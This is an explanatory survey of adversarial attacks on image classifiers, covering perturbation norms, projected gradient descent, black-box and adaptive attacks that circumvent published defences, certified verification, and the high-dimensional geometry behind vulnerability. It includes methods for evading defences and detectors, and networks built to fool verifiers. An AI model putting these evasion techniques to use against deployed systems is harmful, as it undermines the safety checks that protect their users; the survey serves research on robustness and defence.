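# High-dimensional adversarial attacks on deep neural networks: why they are hard to detect, and how data-driven and certified defences compare

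## What an adversarial attack is and how defences are judged

An adversarial attack on a neural network is a deliberate change to the network's input that makes its output wrong. The change is often so small that a person comparing the altered photograph with the original sees no difference. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces the research to 2004, when two groups fooled spam filters by editing the text of e-mails. The field grew large about ten years later, after Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that surprisingly small changes could defeat deep networks for image recognition, and named the altered inputs "adversarial examples". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US standards institute NIST, counts more than 11,000 papers published between 2021 and July 2024 on attacks against machine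 learning and defences against them.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that, for most proposed defences, other researchers soon showed that the original tests were incorrect or incomplete. Researchers therefore now study how to evaluate defences as a subject in its own right, starting with how to measure the size of a change to the input.

### Pictures as points, and the length of a change

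A computer stores a colour picture as a list of numbers, three for each pixel. The pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, measure 32 by 32 pixels, so each consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for networks trained on the much larger ImageNet collection, consists of 150,528. Each number is a brightness level from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255 so that it lies between 0 and 1. A picture is then a point in a space of n dimensions, where n is 3,072 for CIFAR-10 and 150,528 for the larger pictures.

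An image classifier computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. It therefore assigns a label to every point in the input space, even though most points look like static. These labels divide the space into regions separated by boundaries. An adversarial perturbation δ is a small change that moves a picture x across a boundary to x + δ, although a person would still give both pictures the same label.

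Two measures of "short" dominate the literature. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the step, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number:

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\delta_1^2+\dots+\delta_n^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|.$$

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make to the input, measured in the chosen norm. An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker alter every pixel a little, while an ℓ2 budget also permits a large change to a few pixels. If the attacker changes each of an image's n pixel values by exactly ε, the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm is ε for any n, but its ℓ2 norm is ε√n.

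*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public league table of defences, uses the usual ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, or eight and four brightness levels out of 255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and the square root of 3,072 is about 55.4, so changing every number by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 0.0314 × 55.4, or 1.74. For the larger ImageNet picture the square root is about 388, so changing every number by 4/255 gives a length of 0.0157 × 388, or 6.09, which is three and a half times as long even though each number changes half as much.

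Results in one norm are therefore weak evidence about robustness in the other. *RobustBench* also has an ℓ2 table for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.5. An attacker who spreads that budget evenly over the image can change each number by only 2.3 brightness levels, but one who uses it all on a single number can move that number halfway from black to white. On a larger image, the same ℓ2 radius covers a smaller even change. A guarantee of radius 0.5 on a 224 by 224 image covers an even change of about a third of one brightness level.

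Researchers choose these budgets so that the true label should stay the same anywhere inside them, but real attackers don't have to stay within them. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which attackers evaded a commercial phishing-page detector by cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of careful optimisation. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them as a minimum test because a model that fails against tiny, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones.

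### Finding the step with a gradient

Training a network means adjusting its internal parameters to reduce a loss L, a number that is large when the network's output is wrong. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which to adjust them. An attacker uses the same machinery with the roles exchanged: the parameters stay fixed, and the attacker adjusts the picture to increase the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made one version of this the standard test. It bears the name projected gradient descent, and for an ℓ∞ budget its rule is

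$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)\right).$$

Here y is the correct label and α is the step size. In each round, the attacker computes how a small change in each of the n numbers would affect the loss, then moves every number by α in the direction that raises it. The projection Π then returns any number that is more than ε from its original value to the nearest value within that limit. The attacker repeats this until the predicted label changes or the rounds run out. The same method works for other norms, but the direction of steepest increase and the projection differ.

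The sign of each change matters much more in high dimensions. For small changes, the loss rises by roughly the sum of gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient's entry for the i-th number. If every δᵢ is limited to ε, the attacker gets the largest sum, ε times the total of the absolute values |gᵢ|, by giving each δᵢ size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. With random signs, the terms mostly cancel. If the gradient's entries are of similar size, a random change of the same magnitude typically has an effect smaller by a factor of √n, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for the larger picture. A network can therefore withstand random noise and still fail against a chosen perturbation of equal size.

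The search is very short against a network without defences. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, attacked ResNet50, a widely used image network, on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255 and steps of one brightness level. The attack needed a median of three steps per image.

Defended networks take far more computation to test, because attacks on some images succeed only after thousands of steps, and nobody knows in advance which images those are. The usual advice is to allow at least 1,000 steps. Doldo and colleagues calculate that one such test on ImageNet takes as many passes through the network as 100 rounds of training on the whole dataset. They also found that on robust images the search often returns to a point it has already visited. From there it can only repeat itself, so the tester can stop early without changing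 the result.

The procedure can miss a successful perturbation because it follows only local gradients. To estimate how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, and they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Their result is evidence about the networks they examined, and it can be irrelevant to a defence that makes gradients unreliable.

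### What the attacker knows

The formula above requires white-box access: the attacker must know the network's structure and parameters to compute the gradient. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. If the outputs include the scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by submitting many slightly altered inputs. If they include only the label, the attacker can still search along the boundary between two regions. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods of this kind typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker may also train a substitute network, attack it, and use the resulting perturbation on the target, since perturbations often transfer between models.

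Carlini and colleagues recommend testing defences against an attacker who has full knowledge of them. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should remain secure even if everything about it except a replaceable key is public. A model that withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones, but the reverse does not hold.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defender has completely specified the defence, using knowledge of that defence and respecting only the agreed limits on the attack. Adaptive attacks are needed because a defence can stop the standard search without removing the adversarial inputs. For example, one defence replaced a smooth part of the network with a rule that keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero.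 Small changes to the picture then cause abrupt jumps in the output, so the gradient no longer guides the search, even though the decision boundary may be as close to the picture as before.

Attackers can get round such obstacles. If a component has no usable gradient, they can run the real component forwards and use a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. If the defence adds random noise, they can average the gradient over many draws. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested thirteen defences published at leading conferences, including the one that keeps the k largest values, and circumvented them all. Nearly all the original papers had reported adaptive attacks of their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, only a loss better suited to each defence, and they concluded that the task cannot be automated.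 The credibility of a tested defence therefore depends on how much effort went into breaking it.

All these attacks alter the inputs to a trained network without changing the network itself. Data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts some of the training examples. A proof about small changes to an input therefore gives no protection against poisoning.

### Two kinds of defence and two kinds of number

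*Federated Transformed Learning for a Circular, Secure, and Tiny AI* (Guo, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a paper on running AI across wireless networks, divides research on defences into "real-time data-driven defences, and statistically grounded certificate defences". A data-driven defence learns from examples, and its designers judge it by attacking it. The leading example is adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed pictures with their correct labels. A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a given input, no change within a stated radius can alter the label the network assigns.

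Attacks and certificates are both used to bound the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Computing this share exactly is NP-hard and, in practice, infeasible for large networks. A successful attack proves that an input is vulnerable, but a failed one doesn't prove that it is safe. The share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack, called robust accuracy, is therefore an upper bound. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a certificate proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction. It is a lower bound because inputs without a certificate may also be safe.

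Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 pictures and misclassifies 450 of them, either unaltered or under attack, so its measured robust accuracy is 55%. For 380 of the others, there is a proof that no allowed attack can cause a misclassification, so its certified accuracy is 38%. The true robust accuracy lies between 38% and 55%, because neither an attack nor a proof has settled the remaining 170 pictures. A better attack could lower the 55% and a better proof method could raise the 38%, without any change to the model.

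Running several attacks and counting a picture as lost if any of them succeeds tightens the upper bound. *RobustBench* does this with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the pictures that survived the previous ones. Croce and colleagues left certified accuracy out of the table because the lower bounds were usually much looser, especially for networks not trained for certification. *RobustBench* is therefore a good guide to which data-driven defences have survived attack, but it does not show how much robustness can be proved.

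### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and a budget and tries to prove that the label cannot change. It looks for the smallest margin within the budget between the correct class's score and each other class's score. If every margin stays above zero, the input is safe. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the two standard criteria. A verifier is sound if every input it declares robust really is robust, and complete if it declares every robust input robust. An attack that reports "robust" whenever it finds no adversarial example is complete but not sound. It never rejects a robust input, but its report doesn't prove robustness because it can miss adversarial examples that exist.

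Some verifiers are both sound and complete. Most of them split the problem into ever smaller cases, and their worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Faster verifiers are sound but incomplete. The fastest, interval bound propagation, tracks only the lowest and highest value that each unit of the network could take, which can make its bounds too loose. For example, if a quantity z lies between 0 and 1, then z − z is always 0, but calculating from the two ranges alone gives anything from −1 to 1. This slack accumulates through the layers until the bounds can't rule out a change of label, even where none is possible.

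Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier as well as the network. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) points out that a network trained for one method of computing bounds can score worse under another simply because the two do not match. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified methods, describes the conflict between tight bounds and large networks as the field's main obstacle. Some certificates relax soundness slightly instead. Randomised smoothing takes a majority vote over the network's predictions on noisy copies of the input, and its certificate may be wrong with a small probability fixed in advance, for example 0.1%.

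Even a strict proof applies to a mathematical object, while the network in use computes with rounded numbers. In double-precision arithmetic with rounding down, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but subtracting before adding gives 1. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such differences in the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour in response. Every verifier they tested missed the hidden behaviour. A buyer who distrusts the supplier of a network therefore cannot rely on the certificate alone. The result does not mean that ordinary certificates are commonly false, because these networks were built to deceive.

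### Fast or slow, tested or proved

The phrase "real-time" in the division by Guo and colleagues raises a second question, which is how much computation a defence needs. For a system already in use, the phrase most naturally means that the defence adds little time per input. This can conveniently be measured in forward passes, each of which is one run of the network on one input. Adversarial training adds no time per picture, because all its extra computation happens during training and each picture still needs only one forward pass. Many certificates are slow to compute because every prediction requires a hard optimisation or a large number of random samples.

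Whether a defence is certified does not determine how fast it runs. Among certified defences, Guo and colleagues list a statistical filter, which they say cleans data in real time, and randomised smoothing, which they say might not run in real time. Interval bounds are also quick to compute, and the computation they need grows with the size of the network at the same rate as that of a forward pass. Some data-driven defences are slow because they solve an optimisation problem for each input before they return a label. This also makes them hard to test, which is why *RobustBench* excludes them.

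| | Little added time per input | Much added time per input |
|---|---|---|
| Tested by attack | Adversarial training | Defences that run an optimisation on each input |
| Proved | Interval bound propagation | Randomised smoothing; complete verifiers |

The computing time a proof adds also depends on when somebody needs it. An engineer can run a slow verifier once over a test set, publish the certified accuracy, and then deploy the network at its normal speed. Users then know how often the network was provably safe on the test pictures, but have no certificate for their own pictures. Randomised smoothing remains slow after deployment because its guarantee applies only to the majority vote, which requires many forward passes for each prediction.

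## Two concentric spheres and the geometric explanation

Researchers first suspected that adversarial examples came from the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that linear behaviour is enough to produce them if the input has many dimensions. Later work made the more general geometric argument that, in high dimensions, almost every point can lie close to a misclassified point even when misclassified points are extremely rare.

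### Small changes that add up

A linear classifier multiplies each number in a picture by a fixed weight, adds the products, and picks a class according to whether the total exceeds a threshold. The gradient of the total is the vector of weights, so the best attack within an ℓ∞ limit of ε again changes every input by ε, in the direction of its weight's sign. This raises the total by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute value of the weights. For a given m, the rise is proportional to n, even though the limit on each change stays the same.

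Suppose a picture consists of 150,528 numbers, which are added up with weights of +1 or −1, and each number changes by 0.01, or about two and a half brightness levels out of 255. If each change has the same sign as its weight, the weighted sum moves by 0.01 × 150,528, or about 1,505. If the signs are random, it typically moves by only 0.01 × √150,528, or about 4, which is smaller by a factor of √n, where n is the number of values in the picture.

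The aligned change can also contribute more to the total than the picture itself. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the picture, the picture's total is typically no larger than its ℓ2 length, which is at most 388 because no number in the picture exceeds 1. Trained weights follow patterns in the pictures, so real totals can be larger, but no ordinary picture matches the sign of every weight as the attacker's change does.

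Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits. Their linear classifier for telling 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%. When they moved every pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, along the signs of the weights, the error rate rose to 99%. People can see a change of that size but still read the digits easily. A deep network for all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the pictures after one step of the same size along the signs of its gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that deep networks are vulnerable because engineers build them from nearly linear components, which are easier to train.

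*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind this explanation, that a network is linear in the neighbourhood of a picture. Many networks are exactly linear within each of a large number of small regions, so the regions along a line can be counted. The line from a picture to its adversarial version crossed many of them, typically more than a line in a random direction did. The assumption is therefore false as stated, but the attack still works if the loss keeps rising along the line, even at a changing slope. The linear argument still explains why aligned changes are so much stronger than random ones, but not why a network that almost never errs should have errors close to nearly every input.

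### The experiment with two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied that question on a problem whose data they could describe exactly. They drew points at random from two spheres with the same centre in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The network had to classify each point by the sphere it came from. A simple rule can do this without error by checking whether a point's distance from the centre is above or below 1.15, and no change shorter than 0.15 can make it misclassify a point.

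Gilmer and colleagues trained the network, which had two hidden layers, on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then searched for errors with a modified form of projected gradient descent that returned the point to its original sphere after each step. This kept the point's true label the same and ensured that the data could have contained it.

The search started from random points on the inner sphere, and the nearest error it found was on average 0.18 away. The two spheres are 0.3 apart, so a typical point was closer to an error on its own sphere than to the other sphere. It was also far closer to an error than to other data, since the closest pair among 10,000 random points on the inner sphere was 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors by the end of training, although this does not prove that there were none.

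A simpler network shows how a model can be wrong in hundreds of directions without ever failing a random test. Gilmer and colleagues built one whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid,

$$\alpha_1z_1^2+\alpha_2z_2^2+\dots+\alpha_{500}z_{500}^2=1,$$

where the z's are the point's coordinates after a rotation and the network learns the α's. It classifies both spheres perfectly only if every α lies between 1/1.3², about 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, more than 300 of the 500 coefficients lay outside that range, yet another 20 million random points revealed no error. A random point spreads its length almost evenly over the 500 axes, so the sum comes out close to the average coefficient, and coefficients that are too high offset those that are too low. An attacker tilts the point towards the axes where the coefficients are too high, and the sum passes 1.

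With an unlimited supply of training points, the same network reached a perfect solution, so vulnerability is not inevitable on this problem. Some natural methods still fail. Nearest-neighbour classification fails because random points on the outer sphere are about 1.84 from each other but only about 1.64 from points on the inner sphere. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method that makes almost no errors on ordinary or adversarial points, even with a modest amount of data.

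### Why a tiny error region lies near almost every point

The explanation is concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point lies close to any set that holds half the probability. On a sphere of radius 1, the squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n and a typical coordinate is about 1/√n, or 0.045 in 500 dimensions. Almost the whole surface therefore lies in a thin band around the equator, whichever direction is called north.

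Suppose a model's errors cover 1% of the sphere and form a single cap around the north pole. In three dimensions, this cap begins at a height of 0.98, and a point on the equator is about 1.27 away from it. In 500 dimensions, so little of the surface lies near the pole that the cap must extend down to a height of about 0.10 to cover 1%. Most points are near the equator, so they are only about 0.1 away from an error.

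Other arrangements of the errors bring them closer still. Gilmer and colleagues rely on an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which shapes have the smallest surroundings, to show that a cap keeps errors as far as possible from the average point. For an error rate μ, the average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most roughly

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n}.$$

The numerator is the number of standard deviations above the mean beyond which a share μ of a normal distribution lies. It is 2.33 for μ = 1% and grows very slowly as errors become rarer. Doubling the distance in 500 dimensions from 0.10 to 0.21 would require cutting the error rate from 1% to about one in 600,000. At one error in ten million the formula gives 0.23, so the measured distance of 0.18 is unsurprising for a network that passed 20 million tests.

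The formula doesn't depend on the model. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters, and found distances close to this maximum whenever errors were common enough to measure. On this problem, the networks were about as robust as their error rates allowed, so they could become much more robust only by making far fewer errors.

The formula does not apply to a model with no errors, such as the rule based on distance from the centre. But such a model is not robust under every labelling of this kind of data. In *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin consider a single sphere whose northern half is one class and southern half the other. Almost every point lies near the equator, which is the true boundary between the classes, so even the perfect classifier changes its answer after a small step. Whether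 perfect accuracy brings robustness therefore depends on whether the true boundary runs through the bulk of the data.

Similar geometry applies when the network, rather than the data, is random. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) proves that, for several kinds of untrained network, a given input very probably has an adversarial example at a distance of about 1/√d times the input's length. Here d is the input dimension for a fully connected network, but only the number of values at each position for a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position. A raw colour picture has just three values at each position, so the theorem gives little information about convolutional networks that take such pictures directly.

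### A bound for pictures and its assumption

If each of a picture's n numbers lies between 0 and 1, the picture is a point in an n-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 and volume 1, rather than a point on a sphere. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) extended the argument to this cube in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*.

Suppose a classifier assigns some class to at most half of the cube, so the other labels fill at least half. If we expand the region with the other labels by a distance ε in every direction, an isoperimetric inequality for the cube shows that the part still outside has a volume of at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε), whatever the region's shape. Only points in that part can be both correctly assigned to the class and safe from a step of ℓ2 length ε.

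The last ingredient is U, the peak density of the class, which measures how tightly its pictures crowd together. A class spread evenly over the whole cube has U = 1, and one spread evenly over a tenth of it has U = 10. The probability that a random picture from the class falls in the safe part is at most U times the volume of that part. Hence the classifier gets the picture wrong, or an attacker can make it do so with a step no longer than ε, with probability at least

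$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

With U = 1 and ε = 1, this is 99.3%. In an image of 150,528 numbers, a step of length 1 is a root-mean-square change of 1/388 per number, or about 0.66 of a brightness level on a scale of 0 to 255. An attacker can take a step of that length by changing 43% of the numbers by one level each.

The case U = 1 is slightly artificial because the class covers the whole cube, so a classifier that assigns at most half of the cube to that class gets at least half of the class's pictures wrong before any attack. If two classes each fill half of the cube, U is 2 and perfect accuracy is possible, but the bound still gives 98.6%. If a thousand classes each fill a thousandth of the cube, U is 1,000, and a step of length 2 is enough for 99.97%. Moderate crowding therefore makes little difference.

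The guarantee becomes much weaker when the crowding, U, grows exponentially with the dimension. If each number in the pictures of one class varies over only half of its range, the class fills a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of the cube, so U is 2ⁿ. For 150,528 numbers, the formula then gives a negative probability, and so no guarantee, until ε reaches about 182. That is a root-mean-square change of 120 brightness levels, which would ruin any picture. Even if each number varies over 99% of its range, there is no guarantee until ε reaches about 22, or 14 levels per number.

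Classes this crowded can be very robust. For example, one class could consist of dark pictures, with every number drawn uniformly from 0 to 0.5, and the other of bright pictures, with every number drawn uniformly from 0.5 to 1. A classifier that separates the classes at an average brightness of 0.5 makes no errors. A typical dark picture has an average close to 0.25, so an attacker needs a step of length about 0.25 × 388, or 97, to raise it to 0.5. Small attacks are therefore impossible, even though the dimension is the same as before.

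The theorem therefore shows that adversarial examples are unavoidable for classes that are spread out enough, but it leaves open whether classes of photographs are. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, judges that geometry alone probably doesn't explain attacks on real images. Shafahi and colleagues call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable ill-posed, because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the norm. Their bound is also weak for the ℓ∞ norm, because the same expression applies there and the usual ℓ∞ budgets are far below 1.

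### Why a network can withstand noise and fail under attack

Random noise usually misses these errors, even though they lie so close to most inputs. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) explains why. Suppose a picture lies at a distance ε from a flat boundary. Only the part of a movement that points straight at the boundary brings the picture closer to it. When the number of dimensions n is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given direction, so noise of length δ moves the picture towards or away from the boundary by only about δ/√n. Noise is likely to cross the boundary only when its length approaches ε√n.

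For noise drawn evenly from a ball of radius δ, the probability of crossing is at most

$$\tfrac12\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

If the ball is ten times as wide as the shortest attack is long, this is about one in ten million for inputs with 3,072 numbers and less than one in 10³²⁸ for inputs with 150,528.

Sutton and colleagues compared this theory with trained networks. For each test picture they could attack successfully, they tried 2,000 random changes drawn from balls of several sizes, measured as multiples of that attack's length. On the three smaller collections, each network separated only two classes, and the figures are medians over several pairs of classes.

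| Pictures | Numbers per picture | Attack succeeded | Any of 2,000 random changes succeeded, up to 2× the attack's length | Up to 5× | Up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | not measured | not measured | 2.5% |
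| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | not measured | not measured | 1.4% |

The percentages for random changes are shares of the pictures on which the attack succeeded. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded on more than 90% of pictures. For at least 97% of those, 2,000 random changes up to ten times as long as the attack's change all failed.

The flat-boundary formula exaggerates the contrast between chosen and random changes. For random changes five times as long as the attack on CIFAR-10, it gives a success probability of about 3 in 10²⁸ per attempt, so 2,000 attempts should practically never succeed, yet they did for 2.6% of the pictures. Either the boundaries curve towards some pictures, or the attack missed a shorter step. Even so, chosen changes succeed at lengths where random ones rarely do.

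High accuracy, resistance to noise and vulnerability to attack can all come from one simple arrangement. Sutton and colleagues consider two classes that fill overlapping balls of radius 1, with a flat boundary halfway between the centres. If the centres are 0.1 apart in 150,528 dimensions, the boundary is 0.05 from each centre. Points typically lie about 1/388, or 0.0026, from the plane that passes through their class's centre parallel to the boundary, and almost all lie within about 0.01 of it. The boundary therefore separates the classes almost perfectly, but an attacker needs a step of only about 0.05 to cross it. Random noise of length 1, twenty times as long, typically moves a point only 0.0026 towards or away from the boundary and practically never pushes it across.

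A small, fixed gap between typical points and the boundary makes a classifier more stable in everyday use, but it also makes the classifier's weakness almost impossible to find by random testing. When Sutton and colleagues removed the gap, by cutting a ball in half and giving each half its own label, typical points lay about 1/√n from the boundary. The distance that noise moves a point in that direction shrinks at the same rate, so a constant share of random changes crossed the boundary however large n became.

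### What this means for detection

The figures above show that sampling noise around an input and checking whether the label changes is a poor test of whether a network is safe as it stands. Near a flat boundary, with noise ten times as long as the shortest attack, a tester would need about ten million samples per CIFAR-10 picture to expect a single change of label, and more than 10³²⁸ per ImageNet picture. A gradient-based attack finds a direction that changes the label in a few steps. This objection doesn't apply to randomised smoothing, because its guarantee concerns the majority vote and not the network itself.

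Noise is no better at exposing an input that an attacker has already altered. If the altered picture lies just past the boundary, some noisy copies will fall back across it and receive the original label, which a detector could notice. The attacker can prevent this by moving the picture a little further. For a picture of 150,528 numbers near a flat boundary, noise of length 10 typically moves it only 0.026 toward or away from the boundary. If the altered picture is 0.1 past the boundary, fewer than one noisy copy in 10,000 will receive the original label.

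Training on noisy pictures fails for the same reason. Random noise seldom contains the directions an attacker would choose. Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit-recognition networks on pictures with random changes as large as those their attack used. The attack still succeeded on 86.2% of pictures with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Training on attacked pictures lowered the success rate to 17.9%. Sutton and colleagues found that training with large random noise on CIFAR-10 left networks about as vulnerable as before and much less accurate.

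The spheres also pose a problem for detectors that look for traces of tampering, because every adversarial point in that experiment lay exactly on the correct sphere. A test of whether an input belongs to the data would have accepted them all. Gilmer and colleagues also point out that nearly every misclassified point on this problem is close to a correctly classified one. Nothing therefore distinguishes an error that an attacker constructs from one that occurs by chance.

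A classifier that may decline to answer can escape the bound of Shafahi and colleagues because it doesn't have to assign a class to every point in the cube. It could accept only a small region around each class and reject everything else. The attacker can still push ordinary pictures into the rejected region, which stops the system from answering but doesn't produce a wrong label.

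## Photographs at different resolutions as a test of the explanation

The bound of Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee for classes that fill only a tiny part of the cube, such as the dark and bright pictures described above. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) argued that photographs may form such classes, in which case robust classifiers for them may exist. Later experiments on real pictures found that attacks get easier as the dimension rises, but for reasons that the older theorems don't capture.

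### What a robust classifier requires of the data

A picture is safe from every change of ℓ2 length up to ε only if it lies at least ε inside the region that the classifier assigns to its class. In high dimensions, almost all of a region's volume lies close to its surface, so very little of the region is safe. If we scale the inputs to fit in a ball of radius 1, an inequality from high-dimensional geometry limits the safe share of the region's volume to

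$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\le e^{-n\varepsilon}.$$

All CIFAR-10 pictures fit in a ball of radius 27.7, half the diagonal of the cube. A change of length 0.5 is 0.018 of that radius, so with 3,072 dimensions, the safe part is less than one part in 10²⁴ of the region. A classifier can withstand such changes on nearly all pictures only if at least one class has nearly all its pictures in a set this small. Such a class is called "localised" to avoid confusion with concentration of measure, which is a property of the whole space.

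Localisation is necessary for robustness but not sufficient, because two classes could concentrate in the same small set. Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if the classes' sets are also at least 2ε apart, except for small overlaps. The classifier can then assign every point within ε of a set to that set's class.

Pal and colleagues give an example on a sphere that makes the same point as the dark and bright pictures. One class is concentrated so tightly around a fixed point that the older bound gives no information, yet a flat boundary separates it robustly from the other class. They also suggest that natural pictures may be localised, because people classify photographs robustly. Their theorem shows when a robust classifier exists, but does not provide a general way to find one.

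### Attacks on the same pictures at four sizes

Most comparisons between small and large pictures also compare different subjects. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* by shrinking the same pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels square, so that each version contained between 12,288 and 480,000 numbers. They used 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes, and 17,411 AI-generated images, which the networks had to sort by which of ten generators made them.

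For each collection and size, they trained four kinds of network in four ways: without a defence, with adversarial training, on JPEG-compressed pictures, and on pictures cleaned by a denoising program. This produced 192 networks. The attack was projected gradient descent in the ℓ2 norm, with small steps and a limit on the total change that was too large to constrain it. It stopped as soon as the label changed, so the result was close to the smallest change the method could find.

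The table shows how large a change was enough to defeat the most robust network at each size on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. The first figure is the root-mean-square change per number, in brightness levels out of 255, and the second is the ℓ2 length of the whole change.

| Pictures | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 6.59; 2.9 | 2.55; 2.2 | 2.19; 3.8 | 1.68; 4.6 |
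| Food | 4.53; 2.0 | 3.11; 2.7 | 2.37; 4.1 | 1.92; 5.2 |
| AI-generated | 2.15; 0.9 | 1.56; 1.4 | 0.65; 1.1 | 0.45; 1.2 |

The change per number fell by a factor of 2.4 to 4.8 between the smallest and the largest pictures. Part of the fall for seeds comes from comparing different networks, because a different design was the most robust at 64 pixels. For a single design, ResNet50 with adversarial training, the change fell by a factor of 2.4 over the same range. The trend also appeared at other success rates and in networks with the other defences.

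Whether attacks became "easier" depends on the measure, because the ℓ2 length of the whole change mostly rose. Some rise is expected, since enlarging a small picture's perturbation along with the picture would keep the change per number the same and increase the ℓ2 length by a factor of 6.25. On the food photographs the ℓ2 length grew by a factor of only 2.6, so the attacker did benefit from the extra numbers. The benefit would have been larger if a fixed ℓ2 length were always enough, because the change per number would then have fallen by a factor of 6.25.

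Averaged over the target classes, attacks aimed at a particular wrong label needed a change per number only 1.5 to 2 times as large as attacks that accepted any wrong label. For the hardest target class, the change was at most 2.6 times as large. The extra change needed shrank as image size increased for seeds and food, but not consistently for the AI-generated images.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give a geometric reason why the extra distance should be small. For almost every point in the cube, a region that fills a share V of the cube is at most √(ln(1/V)/π) farther away than one that fills half of it. For a region that fills one millionth of the cube, this is only 2.1, whatever the dimension. To apply this to pictures, however, they need the same assumption as Shafahi and colleagues, that no class has its images packed too densely into any part of the cube.

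### Why the older theorems don't explain the result

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested that assumption by fitting a box around the pictures of each class, with its sides along the main directions in which the pictures vary. If the box has volume V, they measure localisation by

$$\lambda=-\frac{\ln V}{n}.$$

A constant λ above zero means the volume shrinks exponentially as the dimension rises. For the food classes, the average λ grew from 0.82 at 32 pixels to 1.53 at 64 and 2.27 at 96, so the classes became more localised as the pictures became larger.

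A class confined to such a box has a peak density of at least e^{λn}. With λ = 1.53, the bound of Shafahi and colleagues doesn't guarantee that adversarial examples exist until the attacker may change each number by about 178 brightness levels. The actual attack on food photographs of that size needed changes of 4.5 levels.

The estimate of λ is rough. A box needs more pictures than dimensions to have any volume, so the researchers made at least 30,000 pictures per class by flipping, cropping and otherwise altering the originals. Each food class had only 500 originals. A box around every possible photograph of a dish could be much larger, but λ would have to be about 1,500 times smaller than the estimate for the bound to explain the measured attack.

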